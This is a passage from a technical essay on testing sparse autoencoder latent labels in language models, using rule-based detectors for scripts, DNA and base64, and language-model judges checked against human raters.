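*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) uses a more recent method that avoids the estimate by classifying each occurrence individually. Tokenizers can report which characters each token covers, and the method uses these positions to find the character that each fragment came from and classify it by script. The paper also warns programmers that token numbers don't always match byte values. All three tokenizers it studies have 256 single-byte tokens, but only MiniMax's tokenizer numbers them by byte value.

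Fragments are more common in some models than in others. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) distinguishes byte-fallback tokenizers, such as Llama 2's, from byte-level ones, such as those of Llama 3, Qwen and OLMo. In a byte-fallback tokenizer, only single-byte tokens can be invalid text. In a byte-level tokenizer, a token can begin or end anywhere, so it can contain the end of one character and the beginning of another. Code that expects only single-byte fragments will fail on such a token.

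### Why a ratio instead of a plain rule

For scripts, a plain rule would give almost the same answers as a log-likelihood ratio. Bricken and colleagues used the ratio partly because they wanted a score that might predict both whether a latent fires and how strongly.

A language model's last step is to compute a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and convert the logits into probabilities. Adding $a$ to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds by $e^a$. Each independent piece of evidence likewise multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by some factor, so the logarithms of these factors add. In a one-layer model, a latent adds its activation, times a fixed weight, to each logit. A latent that promotes Arabic tokens would therefore be most useful if its activation grew with the logarithm of the evidence for Arabic. This argument is an intuition, and it depends on the latent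 acting more or less directly on the logits.

In deeper models, many latents don't promote a coherent group of output tokens. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, checked whether each latent's decoder direction favours such a group, for example "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no latents in the first layers passed, and over half did in the last layer. The exact shares depend on cutoffs that they set at a layer two thirds of the way through the model, but the share still rose in later layers when they varied the cutoffs.

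Their results for Gemma-2 show a high share of passing latents in the early layers as well as the late ones. This does not necessarily contradict this picture, because Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens, so an early latent can line up with an output token just because it detects that token in the input. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested the effect directly by amplifying latents and measuring how much more probable their associated tokens became. The effect was close to zero in the first half of Gemma-2's layers and became large only in the last third.

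There is also a theoretical argument for deep models. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, prove that, under certain conditions, the vector from which a language model predicts the next token is approximately a weighted sum of the terms $\ln P(\text{concept} \mid \text{text})$, plus a constant. By Bayes' rule,

$$\ln P(\text{concept} \mid s) = \text{score}(s) + \ln P(\text{concept})$$

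so each term is the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant. This is encouraging, but one of the conditions is that the text leaves almost no doubt about which concepts are present, and the first few letters of a DNA sequence do leave doubt. The theorem also covers the model's final vector, and doesn't show that any latent of a sparse autoencoder will pick out one term of the sum. Liu and colleagues point to a mismatch here. The logarithm is zero when the concept is certain, whereas a latent is at zero when its concept is supposed to be absent. They train a different kind of autoencoder for this reason.

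The score can still be used to decide whether a concept is present, because whether a string is Arabic doesn't depend on which layer the latent comes from. But in early and middle layers there is little reason to expect activations to rise in proportion to the score, so a weak correlation between the two in those layers is poor evidence against a label.

### When to reduce the score to yes or no

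Specificity and sensitivity both need a yes-or-no answer, so the log-likelihood ratio needs a threshold. For DNA, Bricken and colleagues found that most scores were either clearly positive or clearly negative, and they used zero as the threshold.

The DNA scores are also too large to be correct, which is another reason to ignore their size. Since no probability exceeds 1, a true log-likelihood ratio can't exceed $\ln(1/P(\text{concept}))$, the limit that Arabic text reaches at 6.6. A score of 97 would imply that DNA makes up less than one part in $10^{41}$ of the corpus. The error comes from calculating $P(s)$ as if tokens were independent, when one DNA token makes another far more likely to follow. Using these inflated scores unchanged would let a few long sequences dominate any correlation with the latent's activations.

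A threshold of zero is also more lenient than it sounds. At zero, the string is no better evidence for the concept than a random piece of the corpus, so the probability that it is Arabic is only the base rate of 0.13%. A probability of 50% corresponds to a score of

$$\ln\frac{0.5}{0.0013} \approx 6.0$$

Any threshold between −16.4 and 6.6 gives the same result for whole Arabic characters, because no scores fall in that range. The threshold matters for fragments of characters, because a byte that belongs to Arabic in only 1% of its occurrences scores 2.0 and passes a threshold of zero. For scripts, a threshold of about 6 is safer unless the code identifies each fragment's character.

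Base64 has no such clear gap, because many short tokens could plausibly be either base64 or ordinary text. It makes sense to keep the graded score for correlations and to report error rates at two or three thresholds fixed before the test.

### Checking the detector by hand

An error in the detector looks like an error in the latent. For example, if a latent fires only on DNA, but the detector rejects 20% of those tokens because the sequence contains spaces, the latent's measured specificity will be 80% instead of 100%.

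The detector's false alarms distort measured sensitivity more, because the concept is rare. Suppose 1,300 of a million tokens are Arabic script, and the detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would then report 2,299 instances of Arabic, 999 of them false. A perfect latent would fire on only the 1,300 real ones, so its sensitivity would appear to be 57%.

The first check is to run the detector on strings with known answers. For base64, Josefsson gives test strings such as "foobar", which encodes to "Zm9vYmFy", and "f", which encodes to "Zg==". For Arabic script, the strings should include a Persian or Urdu word, a word with vowel marks, an Arabic comma, a letter that the tokenizer splits, and some Hebrew and Cyrillic.

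Someone then has to check the detector by reading real text. For the DNA latent, Bricken and colleagues drew random examples at four levels of activation, including zero, and at each level separated those the detector accepted from those it rejected. The most useful examples are those where the detector and the latent disagree. In their sample, most of these were failures of the detector, such as the sequence "TGG AGT", which it rejected because of the space. Whoever judges the examples should do so without seeing the activations, since knowing that the latent fired makes it tempting to find the concept in the text.

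If the detector repeatedly makes a particular mistake, the researcher can correct the rule and, as with a reworded label, test it again on new text. The sample should also include cases where the latent and the detector agree, because reading only disagreements misses mistakes they share.

### Which concepts allow such a detector

The method works when the characters alone determine whether the concept is present, as with scripts, encodings and DNA. Bricken and colleagues also found it helpful for hexadecimal and binary numbers. Overlapping alphabets are a risk, since hexadecimal strings also pass the base64 test. Proteins are convenient too, because each position in the sequence holds a known amino acid. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts protein structure, could therefore compute latents' precision for amino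 acids over its whole corpus.

A small change in the label can make a concept impossible to check with a block test. The test can check "Arabic script" but not "Arabic language", because Persian and Urdu use the same script. Japanese has the reverse problem because it is one language written in four scripts, including Latin letters.

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked through thousands of latents and then designed a small formal language for labels. It distinguishes exact strings, variants of a word, and categories of meaning, and these distinctions can be used to sort other labels. A program can search for the exact string "color", and a short list will cover "colors" and "coloring". The category of colour words needs a longer list, which will never be quite complete. Labels that depend on context are harder still. A latent for colours in politics should fire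 on "Green Party" but not on "green apple", and no list of words can separate the two.

Some labels are simpler than they look. Boggust and colleagues give the example of a label about the sequence 54 "indicating a year, time, or numeric reference", which their language reduces to the exact string "54". A text search can test that version, so a rewording like this is worth looking for before giving up on a rule.

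Most latents represent concepts that have no such simple formula. Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked their four concepts for being easy to analyze, and give text about fantasy games as an example of a concept that would be hard to write a formula for. A list of typical words (sword, dragon, quest) would miss some passages about fantasy games and wrongly flag novels that use the same words.

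## What the rule-based tests found for Arabic script, DNA, base64 and Hebrew

Bricken and colleagues ran their detectors on a small one-layer language model, using an autoencoder with 4,096 latents for the layer's 512 neurons. For each of the four concepts, they took the latent most active on it and compared its activations with the detector's output, token by token. They then looked for a matching latent in a second model with the same design and training text but different random starting weights.

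| Latent | Correlation with the detector | Correlation with the closest latent in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

These are Pearson correlations, which equal 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none. The Arabic figures cover about 40 million tokens.

Much of the spread in the middle column comes from differences between the detectors, so the column is not a reliable ranking of the latents. The base64 latent agrees far better with its counterpart in a separately trained model than with the detector, so it must follow some stable pattern that the rule does not describe. This agreement alone doesn't prove that the label is right, because both latents could fail to fire on the same base64 text.

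### Arabic script, strong and weak

The Arabic latent's specificity is 81% overall, 25% among its weakest firings and 98% among those above 5. The weakest group can make up at most about a quarter of all firings, because a larger share would pull the overall figure below 81% even if every other firing were on Arabic.

A weak firing is still informative. A random token has a 0.13% chance of being Arabic, while a token on which the latent barely fires has a 25% chance, about 190 times higher. But three out of four of these firings count as false, and Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, suggests three possible reasons:

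- The detector may be wrong. It rejects spaces and punctuation inside Arabic text, and one of the false firings was on a newline.
- The model may be unsure. If activations reflect its confidence, weak ones should often be wrong, especially in a one-layer model that receives many characters in pieces.
- The autoencoder may be too narrow. If the model uses more concepts than there are latents, the leftover concepts may appear as weak activations spread over many latents.

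Errors caused by the detector should disappear when someone reads the text. Errors caused by the model's uncertainty should occur mostly on ambiguous tokens, such as bytes that several scripts share, and errors caused by a shortage of latents should decrease with a wider autoencoder. There is some evidence that the detector doesn't cause all the errors, since the second model's Arabic latent was more specific at activations between 0 and 1 under the same rule.

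Bricken and colleagues borrowed a plot from research on image models to judge how much weak firings matter. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) studied a neuron that responds to curves of a particular orientation. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. Strong firings were reliably on curves but were too rare to show up in a plain histogram. Most firings were weak, and few of those were on curves.

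They therefore multiplied the frequency of each activation level, $p(x)$, by the level itself. The area under the curve $x\,p(x)$ is the neuron's mean activation, so the plot shows how much each range of levels contributes to the mean. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the mean.

For the Arabic latent, the same plot shows that most of the total activation falls on Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues give no percentage, but it must be above 81% if specificity rises steadily with activation, because stronger firings count for more. Weak false firings therefore add little to the latent's effect on the model's output. But if someone used the latent as an alarm with a threshold of zero, 19 of every 100 alarms would still be false.

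Besides missing the first parts of split characters, the latent failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "ال" (al-, "the") in a sample of random examples. Another latent fired on them instead.

### When the detector and the latent disagree

A disagreement can be the fault of either one, and someone has to read the text to find out which.

| | Concept really present | Concept really absent |
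|---|---|---|
| **Detector accepts, latent silent** | the latent missed an instance | the detector is too broad |
| **Detector rejects, latent fires** | the detector is too narrow | the latent fired falsely |

Detector errors usually make the latent look worse than it is, but an overly broad detector can inflate the measured specificity by counting some of the latent's false firings as correct.

The DNA detector is too narrow because it rejects sequences that contain spaces (such as "TGG AGT"), punctuation or missing bases. Bricken and colleagues read a sample of cases where the latent and the detector disagreed, and the latent had correctly indicated DNA in all but two. All ten random examples with activations above 6 were also DNA, although that result is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

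The string "5'-TCT" is harder to judge. Biologists write 5' to mark one end of a DNA strand, and the latent fires on the characters "'-", before the first base. The detector does not count those characters as DNA. But when Bricken and colleagues set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting the bases that follow. In a one-layer model, a latent can only affect the prediction of the next token, so it makes sense for a DNA latent to fire where DNA is about to begin.

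Changing the label to "DNA is here or comes next" would make this firing count as correct. The token before every DNA sequence would then be an instance of the label, including tokens that don't suggest DNA will follow, and the latent would probably miss most of those. A researcher who changes a label to cover a false firing therefore also has to recount the misses.

In another example, the detector correctly fired on DNA, but the latent did not fire until the next token. The latent may skip the first few tokens of a sequence, which lowers sensitivity more when the sequence is short. Missing two tokens out of ten gives a sensitivity of 80%, while missing two out of a hundred gives 98%.

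The base64 detector has the opposite fault. Its alphabet includes every character used in hexadecimal, a notation for binary data that uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F. Suppose that an eight-character hexadecimal string consists of four tokens, each with a frequency of $10^{-5}$ in the corpus. Its score as base64 is

$$\ln\frac{(1/64)^8}{(10^{-5})^4} = 46.1 - 33.3 \approx 12.8$$

This makes the string about 355,000 times more probable as base64 than as ordinary text. The score is high because the tokens are rare and the rule compares base64 only with the whole corpus, not with other kinds of unusual strings. The model has a separate latent for hexadecimal, so many of these tokens count as misses by the base64 latent.

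If each hexadecimal character has a probability of 1/16, the same string scores 23.9 as hexadecimal, well above its score as base64, so the detector could reject any string that scores higher as hexadecimal. This would rarely remove real base64, because a random eight-character base64 string has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of containing only hexadecimal characters. For a two-character string the chance is 1 in 16, so the comparison should cover several tokens.

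Bricken and colleagues believe the broad rule is the main reason for the low correlation of 0.38. Recomputing the correlation without hexadecimal strings would test this. A narrower rule would still leave some misses, because the latent also fails to fire on some single digits that are part of base64.

The Hebrew detector is too narrow in the same way as the Arabic one. Spaces and punctuation lie outside the Hebrew blocks of Unicode, so the detector counts a firing on a comma in a Hebrew sentence as a false positive. This explains many of the apparent errors among the latent's strongest firings. The weak firings include real errors, especially on other languages with non-Latin scripts. The latent may also miss the byte d7, which begins most Hebrew letters and has its own latent. If the tokenizer split every letter in two and the latent fired only on the second half, its per-token sensitivity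 could not exceed 50%.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of test to an attention layer, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. One latent predicts "board" by induction, the continuation of a pattern from earlier in the text. If "blackboard" has appeared and "black" appears again, the latent fires on the second "black". A simple rule can find this pattern. As with the Arabic latent, the false firings were mostly weak.

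The rule also found 68 cases in a million tokens where the pattern was present but the latent did not fire. Kissane and colleagues read all 68 and concluded that "board" was not a sensible prediction in any of them, often because another word was more likely from the text. If so, the rule is too broad. Their conclusion would be more convincing if the readers had not known that the latent had not fired. Calculating sensitivity also requires the total number of instances. With 68 missed, sensitivity would be 90% if there were 680 instances, but only 32% if there were 100.

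### What the correlation adds and hides

Bricken and colleagues describe correlation as a joint measure of sensitivity and specificity. This is easiest to see when both variables are yes or no. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves that as the number of correct silences grows, the Pearson correlation approaches

$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}$$

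The illustrative Arabic latent, which fires on 780 of 1,300 Arabic tokens, has a specificity of 81% and a sensitivity of 60%, so its correlation would be about 0.70. Unlike accuracy, the correlation hardly changes when more text is added on which the latent correctly doesn't fire. But it doesn't show whether a latent's errors are mostly false positives or missed tokens. The correlation is 0.74 for a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 58%, and also for a specificity of 58% and a sensitivity of 95%.

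The published correlations use the latent's actual activations, so strength matters too. Write $p$ for the specificity, $s$ for the sensitivity and $b$ for the base rate. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation on true firings and $a$ the root mean square activation over all firings. If the concept and the firings are both rare, the covariance between activation and detector is about $b s \mu$. The detector's variance is about $b$, and the activation's variance is about $(bs/p)\,a^2$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

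$$r \approx \sqrt{p\,s} \times \frac{\mu}{a}$$

The last factor exceeds 1 when true firings are sufficiently stronger than false ones. For the invented latent with a specificity of 41% and a sensitivity of 60%, the correlation is 0.50 if we count only whether it fires and 0.55 if we include strength, treating each activation in an interval as equal to the interval's mean. Including strength is useful if weak false firings matter less.

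The factor falls below 1 when the true firings vary a lot in strength. A latent that fired on every Arabic token and nothing else, with an activation of 1 on half of them and 9 on the rest, would make no errors, but its correlation with a perfect detector would be only 0.78. The real latent's 0.74 could therefore reflect missed instances, false firings, uneven activations or a mixture of these.

The correlation $r$ does set a lower limit on the sensitivity $s$. For a given sensitivity, the correlation is highest when all true firings are equally strong and all false ones are negligibly weak. In that case $r = \sqrt{s}$, so the sensitivity must be at least about $r^2$. Measured against each detector, the minimum sensitivity is 55% for Arabic, 64% for DNA and 30% for Hebrew. The limit requires a yes-or-no detector, so it would apply to base64 only if a threshold were chosen for the graded score.

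There is no equally useful upper limit. With a specificity of 81%, a correlation of 0.74 would imply a sensitivity of 68% if activation strength made no difference, but 60% and 90% are also possible, depending on how the activations are distributed. A direct count would be better and would take little effort here. At a base rate of 0.13%, 40 million tokens include about 52,000 tokens of Arabic script, and the detector can find all of them without anyone reading them.

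### Does specificity matter more?

Bricken and colleagues put specificity first to rule out polysemanticity, in which a unit responds to clearly unrelated things. That works only if the detector is narrow enough. If the base64 latent had also fired on hexadecimal strings, the detector would have counted both as base64, and the latent would still have looked specific to base64.

Weak firings are a bigger problem for the argument because polysemantic units tend to show their other meanings at low activations, which is also where the Arabic latent's specificity is lowest. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that there may be some polysemanticity in this range. The activation-weighted plot can show that these firings contribute little, but it's a poor way to find a second meaning because it gives the least weight to the firings most likely to reveal one.

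A latent can also have high specificity for a label that is far too broad, like "animal" for the imaginary pet neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a real case, a latent that fires on apostrophes and little else but misses many of them. Separate latents fire on apostrophes in words like "don't" and "I'll". "Apostrophe" would pass a specificity test as a label for any of the three, though none fires on apostrophes in general.

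Both errors matter in practice. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique of Anthropic's later work on a larger model, considers a safety system that shuts down an AI when a "code error" latent fires too much. That latent fires on many things besides code errors, so the system would raise too many false alarms. Raising the threshold would reduce them, but the system would then miss some real errors.

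An unreliable detector is a better reason to leave out sensitivity. Cammarata and colleagues did not publish a precision-recall curve for their neuron because recall would have depended mainly on images where the neuron did not fire strongly, and therefore on possible labelling errors. The same objection applies to base64, because the rule accepts many strings that are not base64. It is much weaker for Arabic script, because looking up whole characters produces few false alarms.

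### Easy concepts and the closest neurons

Bricken and colleagues chose concepts that were easy to define by rule. For each concept, they studied only the most active latent, which favours high sensitivity. Of the 4,096 latents, 168 never fired in 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. The case studies cover four of the remaining 3,636. They show that such specific latents exist, but provide almost no evidence of how common these latents are.

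The closest neurons did far worse on the same concepts. For each latent, Bricken and colleagues looked for the neuron whose activations correlated best with it:

- For both Arabic and Hebrew, this was a neuron that responds to a mixture of non-English languages.
- For DNA, it was a neuron with only a tiny share of DNA among the examples that activate it.
- For base64, it was a neuron that also fires on code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

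They also searched the strongest examples of all 512 neurons. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, of which 18 were in English, one in Arabic and one in Cyrillic. No neuron had Hebrew among its top examples.

The closest neuron's correlation with the latent was 0.18 for base64 and 0.1 for Hebrew. These figures are not comparable with the latents' correlations of 0.38 and 0.55, which measure agreement with the rule-based detector, because a neuron could match the detector reasonably well without resembling the latent. A fairer comparison would find the neuron that best matches each detector and score it by the same rule, while allowing for there being eight times as many latents as neurons to choose from. For Arabic and Hebrew, choosing a different neuron is unlikely to change the outcome, because a neuron specific to either script would have that script throughout its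 strongest examples, and the search found no such neuron.

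## Rating specificity with a language model

When Anthropic's researchers moved from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chat model, they wanted to test latents for concepts such as neuroscience, which no word list or character model can identify in a sentence. They therefore replaced the rule with a judge model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, a latent's label and passages on which the latent had fired, and asked how well the label fitted.

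They did this for four latents. Two came from an autoencoder with 34 million latents and had the labels "Golden Gate Bridge" and "brain sciences". The other two, for popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure, came from one with a million. The judge rated about 1,000 firings of each latent on this scale:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label has nothing to do with any part of the passage |
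| 1 | The connection is vague, or lies far from the highlighted text |
| 2 | The label loosely fits the highlighted text, or fits something close to it |
| 3 | The label clearly describes the highlighted text |

The scale combines closeness in meaning with closeness in position. A firing on the full stop after a sentence about the bridge and a firing on the name of a different bridge might both get a 2, although only the second is evidence against the label.

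Templeton and colleagues plotted how often each grade occurred at each level of activation. For all four latents, the judge graded the strongest firings as highly consistent with the label, and the grades fell as activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge latent's strongest firings were essentially all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The brain sciences latent also fired on psychology and related philosophy. The transit latent sometimes fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts, which are at least distantly related to tunnels.

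Templeton and colleagues picked these four latents for their straightforward meanings, so they are not a representative sample. Anthropic later found that three of the four have low sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues also applied the scale to randomly chosen latents, which were significantly more specific than randomly chosen neurons from the preceding layer.

### Why weak firings score low

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations. As with the Arabic script latent, weak activations may reflect the model's uncertainty or a flaw in the autoencoder. A latent may also fire strongly on central examples of its concept and weakly on related ones, as the Golden Gate Bridge latent appears to do for other San Francisco landmarks. Interference is another possible cause, because the directions of different concepts aren't exactly perpendicular and one concept can slightly activate another's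 latent. Finally, the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations.

These explanations predict different grades. If the latent fires weakly on related ideas, its weak firings should mostly get 1s and 2s, and a broader label should raise those grades. Interference should produce more 0s, on passages with no sensible connection to the label. Rewording the label would not raise those grades much.

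Templeton and colleagues are not very concerned about low grades among the weakest activations, which they don't expect to be especially meaningful. They had found that rounding small activations down to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. They add that the strongest activations influence the model's behavior the most.

### The Golden Gate Bridge dispute

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* uses the same grades to argue that naming the latent after the Golden Gate Bridge is misleading, like calling water "the drowning liquid". The post infers from the plot that the judge would give the latent's median firing a grade of 0, so the label would fit only the strongest firings. It estimates by eye that these make up less than 10% of all firings, possibly only 1%.

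If the reading is right, a more lenient cutoff wouldn't help. Even a passage about another San Francisco landmark should get at least a 1, so a grade of 0 means the latent typically fires on text that isn't even about a related idea.

The post also objects that Anthropic's feature browser shows examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation, which hides how few firings the upper intervals contain. It suggests printing the share of firings next to each interval. Anthropic's best-known demonstration has the same bias towards strong activations. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. This is good evidence about the effect of strongly activating the latent's direction, but it reveals little about the effect of a weak firing.

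The main reply, from the paper and from a commenter on the post, is that firings should count in proportion to their strength. Whether this saves the label depends on how much stronger the strong firings are. If a share $s$ of firings is strong, and these are on average $R$ times as strong as the rest, their share of the latent's total activation is

$$\frac{sR}{sR + (1-s)}$$

If 10% of firings are strong, they supply half of the total when they are nine times as strong as the others, but if only 1% are strong, they would have to be 99 times as strong. The two ends of the post's estimate lead to quite different conclusions, and counting the firings in each interval directly would show which end is closer.

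The same commenter also argued that weak firings matter because later parts of the model read combinations of latents. Suppose a later unit responds to the sum of the Golden Gate Bridge latent and a latent for positive sentiment. Someone who knows what both latents mean only at high activations can explain the unit's response when one of them fires strongly, but not when both fire weakly. This could happen often, since up to about 300 latents fire on an average token in these autoencoders. The commenter reported that removing small activations harms a model's predictions, though less than removing large ones does.

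The post's author replied that it might be best to treat a latent as inactive below roughly half its maximum activation, and then count the tokens that have any latent above that level. This seems to me the right test of the "strong activations matter" defence. Ignoring a few weak activations would change little, but discarding nine activations in ten could leave many tokens with hardly any latents to explain them.

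The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is well supported for the latent's strong activations. But if no activation threshold is stated, the label probably describes only a small minority of firings.

### Running a rating

The dispute is about weak firings, where the judge's mistakes also affect the results most. Templeton and colleagues checked some of the judge's ratings by hand, and anyone repeating the test should check them more systematically.

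The prompt should contain the label, the passage, the marked token and a definition of each grade. In *FADE*, a framework for testing labels, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) use three grades: absent, vaguely or partly expressed, and clearly present. They instruct the judge to choose the lower grade when in doubt, and they discard every text with the middle grade before calculating their scores.

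That last step can change the result considerably. Suppose a judge finds the concept clearly present in 60 of 100 firings, partly present in 25 and absent in 15. Specificity is 60% if only clear cases count, 85% if partial cases count too, and 80% if partial cases are excluded. Like the threshold, this rule should be chosen before the test.

Like a human reader, the judge shouldn't know which texts made the latent fire, but the four-grade scale reveals this by mentioning "the activating text". One can hide it by adding texts on which the latent was silent, marking a token in every text, shuffling the texts and leaving out the activation strengths. *C²R* (2026), a paper on training autoencoders, gives its judge 15 texts in random order and allows the answer "None". *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) uses equal numbers of texts on which the latent fired and texts on which it was silent. The silent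 texts aren't included in the specificity calculation.

Some of the added texts should be firings of other latents. If the judge says that the Golden Gate Bridge label fits passages chosen for a tax law latent, it is accepting too much. Let $t$ be the share of real instances that the judge accepts, $f$ the share of non-instances that it wrongly accepts, and $p$ the true specificity. The judge will accept a share

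$$a = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

of the firings, so the corrected specificity is

$$p = \frac{a-f}{t-f}$$

With $t = 90\%$ and $f = 10\%$, a true specificity of 98% among strong firings would appear as 88%, and a true 10% among weak ones would appear as 18%. An imperfect judge therefore underestimates specificity among strong firings and overestimates it among weak ones.

A judge that always rejects passages about tax law for the label "Golden Gate Bridge" may still accept passages about the Brooklyn Bridge, so some controls should come from latents with similar decoder directions. Someone has to read the controls that the judge accepts, because a passage chosen for a "San Francisco" latent may well mention the Golden Gate Bridge, in which case accepting it is correct.

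Researchers can also run the whole procedure on controls. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses latents to explain predictions about clinical trials, repeated its labelling and testing on ordinary neurons and on a random dictionary, a set of random directions as large as the autoencoder. A second language model used the labels to identify which passages activated each unit, and it succeeded far more often for the autoencoder's latents than for the neurons or the random directions. If random directions had done equally well, good scores would not have been evidence that the autoencoder had found anything.

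### Checking the judge against people

People should rate some of the same texts without seeing the judge's answers. A random sample may contain few of the judge's rarer verdicts, so it helps to draw equal numbers of accepted and rejected texts, then reweight the results to match the original proportions. *Many Are My Names* (2026) sampled this way to check a steering judge, which decides whether amplifying a latent changed the model's output. Two people independently labelled 191 outputs and agreed on 93% of them.

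Having two people rate the same texts shows how much disagreement comes from the task itself. In *RouterInterp* (2026), two people and a judge model each rated 150 texts against labels for "experts", which are parts of a language model that process only some tokens. The judge agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. Each expert had only six texts, so the results give some evidence about the judge's average performance but little about any one label.

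Percentage agreement can be misleading when most texts don't contain the concept. If two raters each mark 10% of texts at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For these raters, 90% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.44. The two people in *Many Are My Names* had a high kappa of 0.85. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) found a wider gap on a different text-rating task. The best models agreed with people 79% of the time, but kappas between people and models ranged from 0.34 to 0.44.

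*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) used a stricter criterion, the alternative annotator test, which a model passes against a person if it matches the other annotators about as well as that person does. On 100 latents, the judge passed against all three graduate students who took part, with a margin of 0.15 in its favour. The task was to choose which of three sets of texts fitted a label, which is easier than grading a borderline passage.

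### How reliable the judges are

Puri and colleagues compared several judges on labels for Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that Google trained on its Gemma 2 models. They used GPT-4o's ratings as the reference and calculated how often other models' ratings matched them.

| Judge | Absent | Partly expressed | Clearly present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4% | 44.8% | 79.3% |
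| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.7% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0% | 14.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.8% | 22.1% | 20.9% |

The middle grade is clearly the least reliable, which supports leaving it out or at least reporting it separately. The first column is less reassuring than it looks because absent ratings are so common. GPT-4o rated about 243,000 texts as absent and only 20,000 as clearly present. GPT-4o mini disagreed on about 16,000 of the absent ones, slightly more than the number of texts that both models rated as clearly present. Over all three grades, the two models agreed on about 88% of texts, but rating every text as absent would have matched GPT-4o on 85%.

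False acceptances matter less among strong firings, where the concept is usually present. Weak firings are more like the full collection, with few real instances and many chances for a false acceptance. The models date from 2024 and larger ones generally did better, so current judges should make fewer errors. The reference labels came from GPT-4o, so the table can't show how often GPT-4o was wrong.

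*C²R* compared GPT-5-mini with three human annotators. They wrote their own labels for 30 latents and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate each one, making 450 predictions apiece. Their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time on average. Each annotator's scores for the latents correlated less well with the model's, at 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86.

Easy texts probably explain much of the difference. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the standard version of this test in SAEBench, a widely used benchmark whose code *C²R* also uses. The test uses 14 passages per latent, and ten of them are random text, on which a sparse latent almost never fires. A judge that always answered "None" would be right about 71% of the time. Agreement on such a test can be nearly perfect even when there is serious disagreement about weak firings.

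*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) compared model and expert judgments on harder concepts. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and a panel of three psychologists each decided which of 723 candidate latents were valid. The model accepted 286 and the psychologists accepted 138. Both accepted 103, which is 75% of the psychologists' choices but only 36% of the model's. These figures imply 70% agreement overall and a kappa of about 0.31. The judgments were of whole latents rather than single texts, but a judge this lenient about individual firings would badly overstate specificity.

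Using a second judge model is cheaper than recruiting people. *C²R* repeated its scoring with GPT-5, and the two models' scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the type of autoencoder. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared two recent models, GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 250 Gemma Scope latents. They disagreed on whether a latent passed for 13% of latents on one score and 20% on another.

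Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models may share mistakes. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) used a test without labels, in which the judge picks out the text that doesn't belong with a latent's other examples. Across 56 latents, the accuracies of the four larger models correlated with each other at 0.85 or more, and with the human results at 0.84 or less. Part of the gap may be noise, since people judged only 10 to 20 sets of texts per latent and the models judged 100. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the lowest accuracy and the weakest correlations with both the other models and people.

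A consistent judge can still give unstable results if it rates too few texts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested this for Puri and colleagues' purity score, which uses the three-grade ratings to check whether texts with the concept have higher activations than texts without it. The paper measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. When only the wording of the label changed, the correlation was 0.65 on one language model and 0.85 on the other. With new random examples, it was about zero on both. Each new set of examples also produced a new label, so the ratings weren't the only source of instability.

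Rating more firings reduces sampling error. With 1,000 randomly chosen firings, the margin of error on overall specificity is at most about three percentage points. But if only 1 to 10 percent of the Golden Gate Bridge latent's firings are strong, that sample would include just 10 to 100 of them, so strong firings need a separate sample.

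## Measuring sensitivity by filtering a corpus

Measuring sensitivity requires finding instances of the concept without using the latent, and most of the text searched won't contain any. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that in the equivalent search for an image model, paying three crowdworkers to check every picture in the dataset for one concept would cost about $600.

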